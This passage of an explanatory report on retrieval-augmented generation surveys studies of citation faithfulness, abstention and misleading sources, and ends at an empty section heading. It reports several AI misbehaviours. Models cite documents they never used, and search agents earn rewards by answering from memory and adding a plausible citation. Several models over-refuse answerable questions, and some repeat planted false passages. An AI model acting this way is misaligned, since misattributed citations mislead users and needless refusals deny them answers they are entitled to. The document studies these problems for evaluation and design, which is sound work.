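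The model's decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the document and the question. If both contained "Uganda", the model was inclined to cite. Its internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences, which would be odd if the model cited a document because it had found the answer there. This suggests that the model may answer and cite by partly separate processes, even though it had instructions never to cite information from elsewhere.

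The researchers studied one small model answering one-fact questions, and they didn't trace how it produced the answers themselves. But matching names would explain a familiar error, in which a model cites a document that is about the right person or company but doesn't contain the claim.

A simpler test needs no access to the model's internals. Take the cited document away and see whether the model still makes the claim. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) writes the score for a document *d* and a claim *c* as

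P(*c* | *d* present) − P(*c* | *d* removed)

If a model makes the claim 95% of the time with the document and 90% without it, the score is 0.05 and the document had little effect. The test can mislead when two documents contain the same fact, because removing either one changes nothing even if the model relied on them.

Estimates of how often models cite a source they didn't use vary widely. The same paper reports an earlier finding of up to 57%. Using a control that they consider necessary, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) found in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* that models hadn't used the cited source in about one citation in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. They also tested three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers. The agents did no better than the model they were built from, and one did slightly worse. This makes sense, since an agent that answers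 correctly from memory and adds a plausible citation earns the full reward.

### Automated checks and what they miss

A citation helps a reader only if somebody checks the source, and many readers don't. Software can do some of this checking before the answer reaches them.

The simplest check compares each citation with a list of the documents the system supplied. *CITECHOICE* (2026), whose prompts are modelled on commercial search products, instructs the model to use only the source identifiers that its search tool returned. A few lines of code can enforce this by rejecting any other identifier. If the system supplies no documents, software has to look up references in an index, which is less reliable. In the neurocritical care audit, for example, three fabricated references had identifiers that resolved. Agreement between models can help. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, 96% of the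 references that at least three models gave independently were accurate.

Matching a citation's identifier to a real source can't show whether that source is relevant to the claim. *BizSage* (2026) audited references from InternAgent-1.5, a research agent, and found that only five were invented, but about 40% of the genuine ones came from unrelated fields.

Checking quotations against the cited document is stricter and catches invented or altered wording, but it doesn't catch a genuine quotation that fails to support the claim. In the leave example, the model could accurately quote page 6 on carrying over five days and still have no basis for the June deadline. A quotation can also mislead when taken out of context. Hirsch and colleagues found that 4% of AI-Q's verbatim excerpts and 6% of MS-Agent's lacked necessary context.

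Exact matching rejects quotations over trivial slips, so developers often loosen it. FullCite accepts a passage if at least 70% of the distinct words across the passage and the quotation appear in both. Dropping "not" from "Patients should not take these tablets with grapefruit juice" leaves an overlap of 89%, so the altered quotation still passes. FullCite then shows the reader the document's own wording, including the "not", but the claim beside the passage may contradict it.

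An entailment check addresses this by using a second model to judge whether the passage supports the claim. It is the only one of these checks that would catch the June deadline, but it makes mistakes. The checker that Hirsch and colleagues built on GPT-5 mini matched human judgments on 76% of 50 sentences when it had to name the type of error as well as spot one. An entailment check also can't show that the model used the passage or that the passage is true, which matters if a document contains false citations.

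All these checks start from a citation, so they miss claims without one. A system needs a separate rule for uncited claims, such as searching the documents for support and deleting the claim if there is none.

A citation requirement reduces unsupported claims only if claims that fail a check are deleted, and the value of deleting them depends on the checker's accuracy. Suppose an answer makes 100 claims, 10 of them unsupported, and the checker errs as often as GPT-5 did when Cheng and colleagues compared it with human judges. (They tested it on whole responses, which are harder to judge than single claims.) The checker would delete about 7 of the unsupported claims and 25 of the 90 supported ones. The unsupported share would fall from 10% to less than 5%, but the deletions would be worthwhile only if an unsupported claim did at least three and a half times as much harm as a supported one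 did good.

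## Does telling a model to abstain work, and what does it cost?

An instruction to abstain usually makes a model decline more of the questions it shouldn't answer, but it also makes many models decline questions their documents answer. Both effects vary greatly between models. A gate outside the model works even when the model doesn't follow the instruction, though it can let through a badly supported answer if the model gives it consistently.

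### An instruction and a gate compared

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, compared the two methods on three older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. The test had 50 questions, ten for each of five evidence conditions:

- Answerable: the context contains the answer.
- Unanswerable: the context is empty or doesn't contain the answer.
- Conflicting: two sources give contradictory answers.
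- Degraded: the context is on the right topic but lacks the answer.
- Under pressure: the question is unanswerable, and the prompt demands a confident answer.

The model should answer the first ten questions and abstain on the other 40. Hintsanen counts wrong answers to the first ten as hallucinations, as well as any answers to the other 40, even true ones.

Each model answered the test questions under four conditions: with no rule, with an instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient, with a gate that could block answers, and with both. With both, the system withheld an answer if the model declined or the gate blocked it. With no rule, the models hallucinated on 30% to 50% of the questions. The instruction alone cut this to 0% for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and to 6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. The gate alone cut it to between 18% and 24%, and the two together cut it to between 0% and 4%.

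The table shows GPT-4o-mini's mistakes out of ten questions in each condition.

| Mistake | No rule | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld an answerable question | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Answered an unanswerable question | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answered despite conflicting sources | 10 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Answered from degraded context | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Answered under pressure | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

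When told to abstain, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each declined 10% of the answerable questions (top row), which is one question out of ten. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so the test can't show whether the gate is less likely than the instruction to withhold good answers.

In a larger test of whether the models followed the instruction to abstain, Hintsanen gave them 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. He supplied no context, so the only correct response was to abstain. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained every time, but GPT-3.5-turbo abstained only 62 times. The gate blocked 98 to 100 answers from each model.

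An organisation running a weak model therefore has good reason not to rely on an instruction alone. The 62% may make GPT-3.5-turbo look slightly worse than it was, because the software counted a reply as an abstention only if it began with the word "abstain", and would have counted "I don't know" as a hallucination.

### How the gate scores an answer

The gate calculates a support deficit, *S*, from three signals that a developer can measure without access to the model's internals:

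*S* = 1 − (*A* + *P* + *C*) / 3

*A* is self-consistency, the share of the model's three answers to the same question that agree with the majority. *P* is paraphrase stability, the overlap between the model's answers to the original question and to a reworded version. *C* is citation coverage, the share of the answer's content words that also appear in the context. All three range from 0 to 1. The gate blocks the answer if *S* is above 0.55.

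When sources conflicted, the answers that wrongly passed had an *A* of at least 0.67, a *P* of at least 0.46 and a *C* of at least 0.26. Even at those minimums, *S* is 1 − 1.39/3, or 0.54, so the answer passes. Suppose one document gives a warranty of two years and another gives three. A model that chooses two years will probably repeat it each time and use words from the first document. All three signals then look good, although the documents don't settle the question. Hintsanen suggests adding a separate check for contradictions in the sources.

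The formula also helps explain the gate's success in the 100-question test. With no context, *C* is always 0, so an answer passes only if *A* and *P* add up to at least 1.35. If two of the three answers agree, *P* has to reach 0.68, which requires a lot of shared wording for two free-form replies. A one-line check for an empty context would have blocked all 100 answers without calling the model.

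The signals are crude in other ways. Citation coverage only counts shared words, so it can miss a "not", as FullCite's loosened quotation check can. Self-consistency depends on randomness in the model's replies. If a developer turns that off, three identical answers may show only that the model repeats itself. By Hintsanen's count, running the gate and the instruction together takes about 22 model calls per question.

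### Why fewer errors prove little

A program that always replied "ABSTAIN" would never hallucinate, and it would be right on 40 of Hintsanen's 50 questions. That 80% accuracy is higher than all three models scored with no rule (50% to 70%) and equal to GPT-4o-mini's score with the gate. In the test with no context, the program would score 100%.

If a study reports only a fall in errors, readers can't tell a careful system from one that has stopped answering. The study also needs to report how many answerable questions the system still answers, and to test enough of them for that figure to be reliable. Hintsanen reports the figure, but from only ten questions.

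The study gives limited support for using both methods together. On the 50 questions, adding the gate to the instruction made no difference to the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-3.5-turbo made one fewer mistake. In the test with no context, GPT-4o-mini abstained 100 times with the instruction alone and 98 times with both. If either method can block an answer, using both should not reduce abstentions. The model probably replied differently from one run to the next, which suggests that differences of one or two questions are noise. GPT-3.5-turbo's increase from 62 to 100 abstentions in the same test is too large to dismiss as noise.

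Hintsanen also wrote the 50 questions by hand and tried only one wording of the instruction, though wording can matter a great deal. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models neutral evidence and varied the conversation before the question. When an earlier assistant message stated an answer confidently, a Gemma model abstained 32 percentage points less often. When the user insisted on a claim, gpt-oss abstained 41 points more often, perhaps because it was being asked to confirm the claim and replied that it couldn't.

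### Flaws added to questions and passages

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test, built from questions that leading models could answer from the supplied text, 100 with a single document and 100 with ten passages. Language models introduced flaws into the question or the text using 176 techniques, and an altered version entered the test only if four models all approved it.

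One technique is to remove a necessary fact, such as the name of a chief executive. Another is to ask about a company's Mars division when the company has none. A third is to ask for a city's average income when the text gives only two people's salaries. Each type of flaw comes in three strengths. At the lowest, a careful reader can still work out the answer, so the test also detects models that refuse too readily.

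The models, from 2024 and 2025, could either answer or refuse with a code for the reason. A refusal counted as accurate only if the model chose the right reason. With one document, Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest refusal accuracy, 73.0%. With ten passages, it fell to 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest, 47.4%. The remaining 53% for DeepSeek-R1 includes both answers and refusals for the wrong reason. Some of the errors may come from the test, since an expert who checked a sample of the ten-passage questions passed only 88% of them.

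A low error rate can be misleading if it counts only the questions a model wrongly answered. With one document, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of those it should have answered. Models that missed fewer refusals tended to refuse wrongly more often (correlation −0.78). The 60% probably overstates how often GPT-4o would refuse ordinary questions, because every answerable question in this test contained a slight flaw.

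Models were good at detecting when a fact was missing altogether, but bad at detecting when the text had the wrong level of detail, as in the example of the city's average income. The best model handled only 31% of the level-of-detail questions correctly. Extending Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning to as many as 4,096 tokens improved its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point.

### Refusing when the documents have the answer

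*LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models abstain on ordinary questions they should answer. It has 54 questions about fictional companies and people, so models can't answer from memory. The researchers removed the relevant documents to make 54 unanswerable versions, and added six questions whose documents were contradictory or cut off. Each model was instructed to answer from the context and to say so when it couldn't. The table averages results in Japanese and English for four models released in 2025.

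| Model | Declined answerable questions | Failed on questions it should have declined |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.9% | 4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.3% | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 6.5% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.8% | 18% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the safest of the four models on unanswerable questions, but it refused about a quarter of the answerable ones. If 80 of every 100 questions were answerable, then at roughly the rates in this test, Claude Sonnet 4 would give 55 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and GPT-5 would give 67 right and 9 wrong. Claude Sonnet 4's extra caution would lose 12 right answers and avoid 4 wrong ones. If abstaining carries no penalty, that caution is worthwhile only when a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right one does good.

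Claude Sonnet 4 declined 8 of the 54 answerable questions in Japanese and 20 of the same 54 in English, a surprising difference. These rates are imprecise because there were so few questions, but an organisation that works in several languages should test the model in each one.

The way a developer prepares documents can also cause refusals. When a long table was split into several passages that arrived out of order, nearly all the models failed to find the right figure, and they often abstained even though all the data was there. In that case, restoring the order of the passages would help more than rewriting the instruction.

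### Search and abstention

Supplying passages can make a model less likely to abstain. Joren and colleagues found that passages reduced Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate from 84% to 52% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 19%. Part of that drop is desirable, since the passages answered some of the questions. But when the passages didn't contain enough information to answer, the models gave many wrong answers instead of abstaining.

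In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) measured how search affects accuracy and abstention on 1,188 questions. Half were unanswerable because nobody knows the answer, because the question has a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or because it leaves something out ("What is the capital of Georgia?" could refer to the country or the US state). Across nine models, search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered abstention on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Xie and colleagues define over-searching as continuing to search after more results have stopped helping.

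One cause is that documents seldom record what people don't know. When every retrieved document suggested that a question had no answer, the models abstained 89% to 99% of the time. But only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions did. Adding newly written documents of this kind to the collection raised abstention by only about 4 percentage points, perhaps because the search tool ranked them poorly.

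Xie and colleagues got a larger improvement by telling six search-enabled models that abstaining was a valid response. Abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 50.2% to 60.2%, while accuracy on answerable ones fell from 71.4% to 69.9%. Adding examples of good refusals to the prompt raised abstention to 63.4%, with accuracy at 69.6%, but the models still answered over a third of the unanswerable questions.

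If 80 of every 100 questions are answerable, the plain instruction prevents about two bad answers and loses just over one right one. That is worthwhile for most organisations, but the effect varies widely between models. Qwen3-235B's abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose by 16 percentage points with no loss of accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B's rose by 17 points, but its accuracy fell by 5.5 points. o4-mini's abstention rate rose by only 3 points.

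But search can also make models abstain more often. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about the video game Minecraft. The models could search only pages from before April 2025, and 300 of the 1,000 questions were about things the game's wiki documented later. The models admitted they didn't know on 17.1% of those 300 questions without search and on 56.4% with a single search.

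The results may differ because of whether the problem is in the source or in the question. One question asks how much protection copper horse armour gives, and the old pages list leather, iron, gold and diamond armour but not copper. A model that reads the list can detect that copper is missing. The questions used by Xie and colleagues are usually flawed themselves, and a search for tigers and eggs returns plenty of text about both.

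More searching undid part of the benefit in the Minecraft test. When models could make up to two further searches, correct abstention fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only slightly, from 68.5% to 69.3%. After one search, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube. After searching again, it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes.

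Stricter prompts and training can make models decline answerable questions. When Thakur and colleagues used the *RefusalBench* prompt, which allows answers only from the context, models declined many of the answerable Minecraft questions. Trust-Align 3B, a small model trained to abstain, correctly abstained 89.3% of the time but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions.

### A gate that checks the passages

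A gate that withholds answers can check the passages instead of the answer. Joren and colleagues had a second model assess whether the passages were sufficient to answer the question. They used this assessment and the answering model's stated confidence to predict how likely each answer was to be wrong, then withheld the answers with the highest predicted risk.

This gate did as well as or better than one that used confidence alone at most levels of coverage. When Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70% of the questions in HotpotQA, the gate raised the share of correct answers by more than 5 percentage points. Checking the passages didn't improve results for Gemma 27B on a harder set, where the model got only 18% right overall.

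Joren and colleagues chose not to block every answer when the passages were insufficient, because models often answer such questions correctly from memory. A source-only rule forbids answers from memory, so under that rule it is right to block them all. Their best checker of whether passages are sufficient, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was right on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult examples. At that rate, the system would wrongly block about 6% of answerable questions, similar to GPT-5's rate of over-abstention in *LIT-RAGBench*.

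This kind of gate should in principle catch the conflicts that Hintsanen's gate missed, because it treats contradictory passages as insufficient when they don't settle the question. It can't catch a passage that clearly states something false. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tests that case on small models.

### Results for newer models

In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models, without documents, on 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research. Each question offered four answers and the option "I abstain from answering". One version included the right answer among the four. The other replaced it with a false one, so the correct response was to abstain.

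The table shows approximate results per 100 questions for four of the models, worked out from the published rates.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Abstained with no right option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 34 | 3 | 63 | 74 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45 | 19 | 36 | 47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56 | 38 | 6 | 10 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 58 | 42 | 0 | 2 |

Astra has a high over-abstention rate, 63%, but it gave 39 fewer wrong answers than 5.6 Sol and only 24 fewer right ones. So even when a right option is available, Astra is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about 0.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

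Removing the right answer raised abstention by an average of only 5 percentage points across the eight models. Even Astra chose an answer about a quarter of the time when every option was false. How often the models abstain seems to depend mostly on how hard a question is for them, and much less on whether any of the options is true. No Arctic specialist reviewed the questions, so some may be faulty, and abstaining on a faulty question would be reasonable.

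Newer models do better when the evidence is visibly missing. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) gave three Claude models 18 scientific tasks with data and added an option stating that the data were insufficient. Claude Opus 5.5 never chose that option when the data were intact, but chose it 59% of the time when the relevant evidence was withdrawn. Adding the option reduced how often the model still picked the original answer without that evidence from 85% to 37%. On this small set of tasks, the option prevented more than half of these unsupported answers and caused no needless refusals.

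Current search agents can also keep searching after they have found evidence that justifies a refusal. *HopRefusalBench* (2026) tracked when agents found that evidence. GPT-5.4 kept searching after that point in about 12% of cases and Kimi-K2.6 in 51%. The extra searches take time and money even if the agent eventually refuses.

### What a useful refusal contains

A bare "I don't know" leaves the user no better off. A useful refusal says what the system searched, what is missing and where to go next. Here is an invented example for an employee who asks whether foster carers get parental leave:

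> I searched the staff handbook and the 2026 leave policy. They cover leave for birth and adoptive parents (handbook, pages 12–14) but do not mention foster carers. The HR leave desk can tell you whether you qualify.

The list of documents lets the employee judge whether the answer might be elsewhere, such as in a newer policy. The second sentence passes on what the search did find, and the third reduces the harm done by the refusal (*c* in the earlier calculations). Software should fill in the documents from the search log and the contact from a fixed directory, because a model could make them up.

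If a model's sources don't mention foster carers, it doesn't follow that foster carers get no leave. Thakur and colleagues call the corresponding mistake in their test a premise denial, in which a model treats something missing from its sources as if it didn't exist. Asked about copper horse armour, which gives 4 armour points, Qwen3 32B replied that it wasn't a recognised item and would therefore give 0. Gemma 4 31B gave a much better reply, saying that the passages listed only the other four kinds and that it would need to know whether a copper one existed.

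A refusal also has to give the right reason, so the user knows what to do next. If a fact is missing from the documents, the user needs another source. If the question is ambiguous, they only need to clarify it, for example by specifying whether they want the capital of Georgia the country or Georgia the state. The models that Muhamed and colleagues tested often confused the two problems and used "missing information" as a catch-all. When GPT-4o correctly refused a question about a single document, it gave the right reason only 54% of the time.

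## What happens when the sources are wrong or contradict each other?

A model can use only the supplied documents, cite the right passage, abstain when the documents don't contain the answer, and still tell the user something false. These three rules make an answer match its sources, which may themselves be wrong. In May 2024 a search engine advised people to add glue to pizza sauce. Pham Van and Tran (2026) point out in *Don't Pick a Winner* that this advice was faithful to a page the engine had found, a joke in a forum thread.

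Models detect missing evidence far more reliably than wrong evidence. Telling a model to rely on its documents makes it more likely to repeat their errors, even when it could have answered correctly without the documents.

### Missing evidence and misleading evidence

In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan compared the two problems with a test called GRAB-RAG. Three small models answered the same questions with four different sets of five passages:

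- Supportive: all five passages contain the answer, though some are repeats.
- Degraded: three passages contain the answer and two don't.
- Missing: no passage contains the answer.
- Misleading: one passage supports a wrong answer, and the other four contain no answer.

The right response is to answer from supportive or degraded passages and to abstain when the evidence is missing or misleading.

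Software made each misleading passage by replacing the correct answer with something of the same kind, such as another person's name. For the question of who sang "I'm gonna run away from you", the original passage names Tami Lynn, born in New Orleans in 1942. The altered passage changes only the name, to Anne Archer, and reads just as smoothly. The software made a clean swap for 532 of the 1,000 questions.

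| Method | Answered, misleading passages | Answered, supportive passages | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention instruction | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Instruction to abstain | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% |
| Abstention with step-by-step reasoning | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Comparison with the closed-book answer | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Entailment check | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

The last column covers only questions that a model answered correctly when given supportive passages and the plain instruction to abstain, so the figure for that instruction is zero by definition.

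With that instruction, the models answered at most 3% of questions when the evidence was missing, but 41.6% when it was misleading. The rate for misleading evidence ranged from 13.6% to 74.3%, depending on the model and the set of questions. About 63% of the answers to misleading passages repeated the planted error, and only 3% were correct.

Asking the models to reason step by step about whether the context was sufficient helped little, unsurprisingly, because the altered passage contains enough information to answer the question. It also raised needless refusals on degraded passages from 8.7% to 11.5%.

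The prompts told the models to use only the provided context, and the context named Anne Archer, so a model that gave her name followed its instructions and gave a supported answer. It could have recognized the error only from memory, which a source-only rule forbids it to use.

The models were misled less often on HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts. Setiawan suggests that changing one of those facts can leave a visible inconsistency. Some swaps were also absurd, such as one that replaced the Dutch Empire with Samuel Adams Brewery as the opponent of the Republic of Indonesia. About 13% of 200 audited swaps were broken in ways like this, but excluding them hardly changed the results.

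### Checking passages against the model's memory

The two cross-checks at the bottom of the table use the model's memory to check its answer from the passages. The model answers the question from the passages, then again without them. If it declines to answer without them or reports confidence below 50 out of 100, the answer from the passages stands.

Otherwise, the simpler check compares the wording of the two answers and abstains unless they nearly match. This cut answers to misleading passages to 13.3%, but it also discarded half of the models' correct answers from sound passages. If 5 questions in 100 bring back a misleading passage, the check would stop one or two misled answers and some ordinary mistakes, but lose half of the correct answers to the other 95.

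The entailment check uses a separate model to compare each passage with the closed-book answer, and abstains if any passage contradicts it. It kept more correct answers and was almost as good at blocking misled ones. But the check fails when the model's memory and the altered passage give the same wrong answer, because it finds no contradiction.

Both checks are less reliable because these models have limited knowledge. Without documents, the models correctly answered only 12% of the questions used in the misleading condition, so their answers from memory often contradicted passages that were right. Setiawan confirmed this by giving the entailment check the true answer, which a working system would not have, in place of Llama 3.1 8B's guess. On one set of questions, the share of right answers withheld fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, while the model still answered only about 7% of the misleading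 questions.

When a passage contradicts a model's memory, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is wrong. Pham Van and Tran demonstrated this with AdaCAD, a method that pushes a model harder towards a passage the more that passage changes the model's prediction. When the passage was wrong, the average push was almost the same whether the model's own answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367). On questions that Llama 3.1 8B could answer correctly without a passage, AdaCAD gave wrong answers with 70% of the misleading passages, compared with 20% for ordinary prompting.

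### Do larger models resist better?

GRAB-RAG's models have 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to larger models. A model that has learned more facts has a better chance of detecting an error in a source, and its memory is more useful for checking the source.

In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 15 systems, including several leading models. For each model, they counted only the questions it had answered correctly without documents. They then changed one statement in a document to support a particular wrong answer. In one prompt, they told the model to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken. In the other, they told it to prefer its own knowledge when the documents conflicted with well-known facts. The table shows how often models switched to the wrong answer supported by the altered document on English medical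 exam questions.

| Model | Documents come first | Own knowledge can override |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.7% | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.6 | 21.4% | 9.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.6% | 10.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.7% | 24.3% |
| Search-R1 | 52.6% | 43.8% |

The large models did much better than Llama 3 8B or Search-R1, an agent trained to search. But when told to give the documents priority, GPT-5.6 still replaced a correct answer with a false one about a fifth of the time. When the documents were sound, that instruction raised the average accuracy of the seven large commercial models only from 89.6% to 91.4%.

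These questions favour the looser instruction because large models already know most of the answers. GPT-5.6 got 912 of 1,000 right with no documents. It doesn't know a company's refund policy, so it makes sense to prioritise the documents for questions like that. The prompts also required a single answer, so the test doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 would have abstained if allowed.

*DRNOISE* (2026) covers a harder case, in which a model searches a collection that contains both evidence for the correct answer and a false answer that is easier to find. In one of its 100 tasks, the model must identify which supplier had a current safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The certificates and delivery records point to Brindle Components, but no single record states this. The researchers then added a short trade review that wrongly named Orison Fabrication.

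Adding one false document to each task cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 82% to 16% and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 96% to 26%. GPT-5.4 found at least one true record in every case, but it stopped after an average of 4.5 searches instead of 7.1. With all the records and the false document in the prompt, it answered 91 of the 100 tasks correctly. It could usually resolve the conflict when it had all the evidence, but it rarely gathered enough.

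A general instruction to verify the evidence raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 28 in a single run of the 100 tasks. An instruction to check summaries against the underlying records raised it to 67. Whoever wrote the second instruction knew what form the error would take, so the gain is likely to be smaller in a real deployment.

### Claims that arrive with a citation

Documents often contain their own references, which can affect how a model treats a claim. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tested seven models on true and false claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Each claim appeared with a real citation, a fabricated one or none. Adding either kind of citation raised every model's error rate, averaged over true and false claims.

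Fabricated citations raised error rates most when the claim was true. The increase ranged from 3 percentage points for DeepSeek V3.2 to 22 for Llama 3.1 8B, and Khurana and colleagues interpret it as models denying correct facts. Commercial models were affected too, with GPT-5.4 mini's error rate rising by 20 points and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 15. Real citations on true claims also raised error rates in six of the seven models.

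On false claims, Llama, Claude and GPT made fewer errors when given a fabricated citation, while Phi-4 Mini and both Gemma models made more. Those first three were also the only models that got much worse on true claims. They may have become more likely to reject any claim with a doubtful reference, whether or not it was true.

Legal claims were the most resistant, perhaps because legal citations have a distinctive form. DeepSeek V3.2 was wrong on 7% of legal claims with a legal citation, but on 36% of those with a citation from another field. The journal's prestige made no consistent difference.

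The exact rates are uncertain. A small model, Qwen3-8B, judged the replies and couldn't look up the sources. If a tested model rejected a true claim because it recognised the reference as fake, the judge may have counted that as an error. The "real" citations attached to general-knowledge claims came from papers in other fields, so they didn't support those claims.

### How reliable the documents need to be

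Whether a model should defer to its documents depends on how often they are right. Pham Van and Tran score a right answer as 1, a wrong one as −1 and an abstention as 0. If the documents' answer is right in a share π of cases, any fixed rule has an average score of

S(π) = π × S(1) + (1 − π) × S(0)

where S(1) is its score when the documents are right and S(0) its score when they are wrong.

Suppose a system that follows its documents scores an average of 0.70 when they are right and −0.65 when they are wrong, while a model that answers from memory averages 0.25 in both cases. Following the documents is better only if they are right more than two-thirds of the time. A well-kept staff handbook should easily be right that often, but web pages on a disputed subject may not be. A model answering from memory would also score far below 0.25 on questions about a company's internal rules, so following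 even a mediocre handbook would be better for those.

### Curating and dating the sources

An organisation can raise π by improving its collection. It helps to know why sources disagree, because each reason calls for a different response. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had experts examine web pages for 458 questions and record the reason for any disagreement.

| Why the sources differ | Questions | Example | Suitable response |
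|---|---|---|---|
| Some are out of date | 62 | How many countries recognise same-sex marriage | Give the latest figure |
| Each covers part of the answer | 115 | Whether public transport is faster than driving | Combine them |
| Opinions or findings differ | 115 | Whether fasting helps people with diabetes | Set out both sides |
| One is false or misleading | 5 | When a television season was released | Use the reliable source |

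The remaining 161 questions had no conflict. The researchers deliberately included questions likely to produce disagreement, so the proportions aren't typical of ordinary searches. Still, outdated pages were 12 times as common as false ones, which suggests most organisations should worry about old documents before planted ones.

The best remedy is to remove superseded documents from the collection so that the model never receives them. If old versions have to stay, each passage needs its own date, because a policy usually gives its date on the first page and that date is lost when software splits the document into passages.

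A rule's effective date matters, not the date somebody uploaded the file. The newest document isn't always the right one, since a draft or a staff newsletter may be more recent than the policy in force. Somebody has to be responsible for keeping an up-to-date record of which documents have authority. Even then, a misprinted dose in the current leaflet will go unnoticed unless someone who knows the correct dose reads it.

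Extracts that are too short can also make sources appear to conflict when they don't. Cattan and colleagues found search extracts that seemed to disagree about when Toyota began, with dates including 1933, 1937 and 1955. In the full articles, the dates referred to different events in the company's history.

### Requiring independent sources

A system can also refuse to answer unless two sources agree. Suppose each document is wrong about a given fact 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 1 of 400 cases, and they will seldom make the same mistake. But if one document copied the fact from the other, the second adds no evidence and the error rate is still 5%.

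Models are poor at distinguishing independent sources from repeated claims. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?* that 13 open models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but that repeating the less credible claim could reverse this preference. Software should therefore count the sources, using a record of where each document got its information, so that three pages quoting one press release count as one.

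Many internal facts have no second independent source. A single document defines a company's leave policy, and other pages that mention the policy are copying it. Requiring two independent sources would block nearly every answer about leave, so it is better to designate one document as authoritative. A two-source rule suits outside facts with serious consequences, such as a drug interaction that two reference works have assessed separately.

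### Reporting a conflict

When the documents don't show which source is right, the system can tell the user about the disagreement. Here is an invented reply about a warranty:

> The 2024 leaflet gives a two-year warranty, and the 2026 terms of sale give a three-year one. The terms do not specify whether they apply to earlier purchases. The service desk can confirm which warranty applies to your purchase.

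Asking a model to point out conflicts between sources doesn't reliably work. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, had three models write reports from contradictory web pages. With no special instruction, 51% of the claims in GPT-5.4 Mini's reports were supported by some pages and contradicted by others. Detailed instructions to hedge, attribute claims and mention conflicts lowered that only to 50%, and for Qwen3-32B the figure rose from 54% to 56%. The measure may be too strict, because it can penalise a report that fairly attributes one view to each source.

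A separate check for contradictions worked better than an instruction alone. A model compared every claim in a draft with each document, marked whether the document supported or contradicted it, and then revised the answer. On a two-choice version of TruthfulQA, this raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% for the instruction alone. When the check detected a conflict, the revision corrected 74% of the wrong answers and changed 3% of the right ones to wrong ones.

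Such a check could catch the conflicting evidence that Hintsanen's gate let through, but it requires many comparisons. Checking 10 claims against 5 documents takes 50. The check can also favor the majority view over the correct one. One model was asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore and correctly answered that only importing and selling it are. It then changed its answer because several documents that looked authoritative contradicted it.

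If a search returns only the document that contains an error, the model can't catch the error by comparing documents. It might catch it from memory, provided it states what it knows before reading. Pham Van and Tran tested Qwen3.5-35B on questions it could answer without any documents. When given a wrong context and allowed to use its own knowledge, it answered only 8% correctly. When it first wrote notes on what it knew, it answered 67% correctly.

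A system could use such notes to warn the user while still answering from the documents, for example by adding that the stated dose is much higher than usual. The warning would draw on the model's memory, so it should be clearly separate from the sourced answer. The notes don't help with facts the model never learned, such as the terms of a company's warranty.

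## What happens when all three rules are applied together?

Organisations that adopt these rules often put all three into one prompt. In a 2026 audit of drug-safety answers, such a prompt stopped five models from guessing without evidence and removed nearly all of their overconfident reassurance. But the prompt also told the models when evidence was missing, so the audit shows that they follow an instruction to abstain but doesn't show whether they can judge when to abstain. The few experiments that come close to separating the rules don't establish how much each rule contributes.

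### An audit of drug-safety answers

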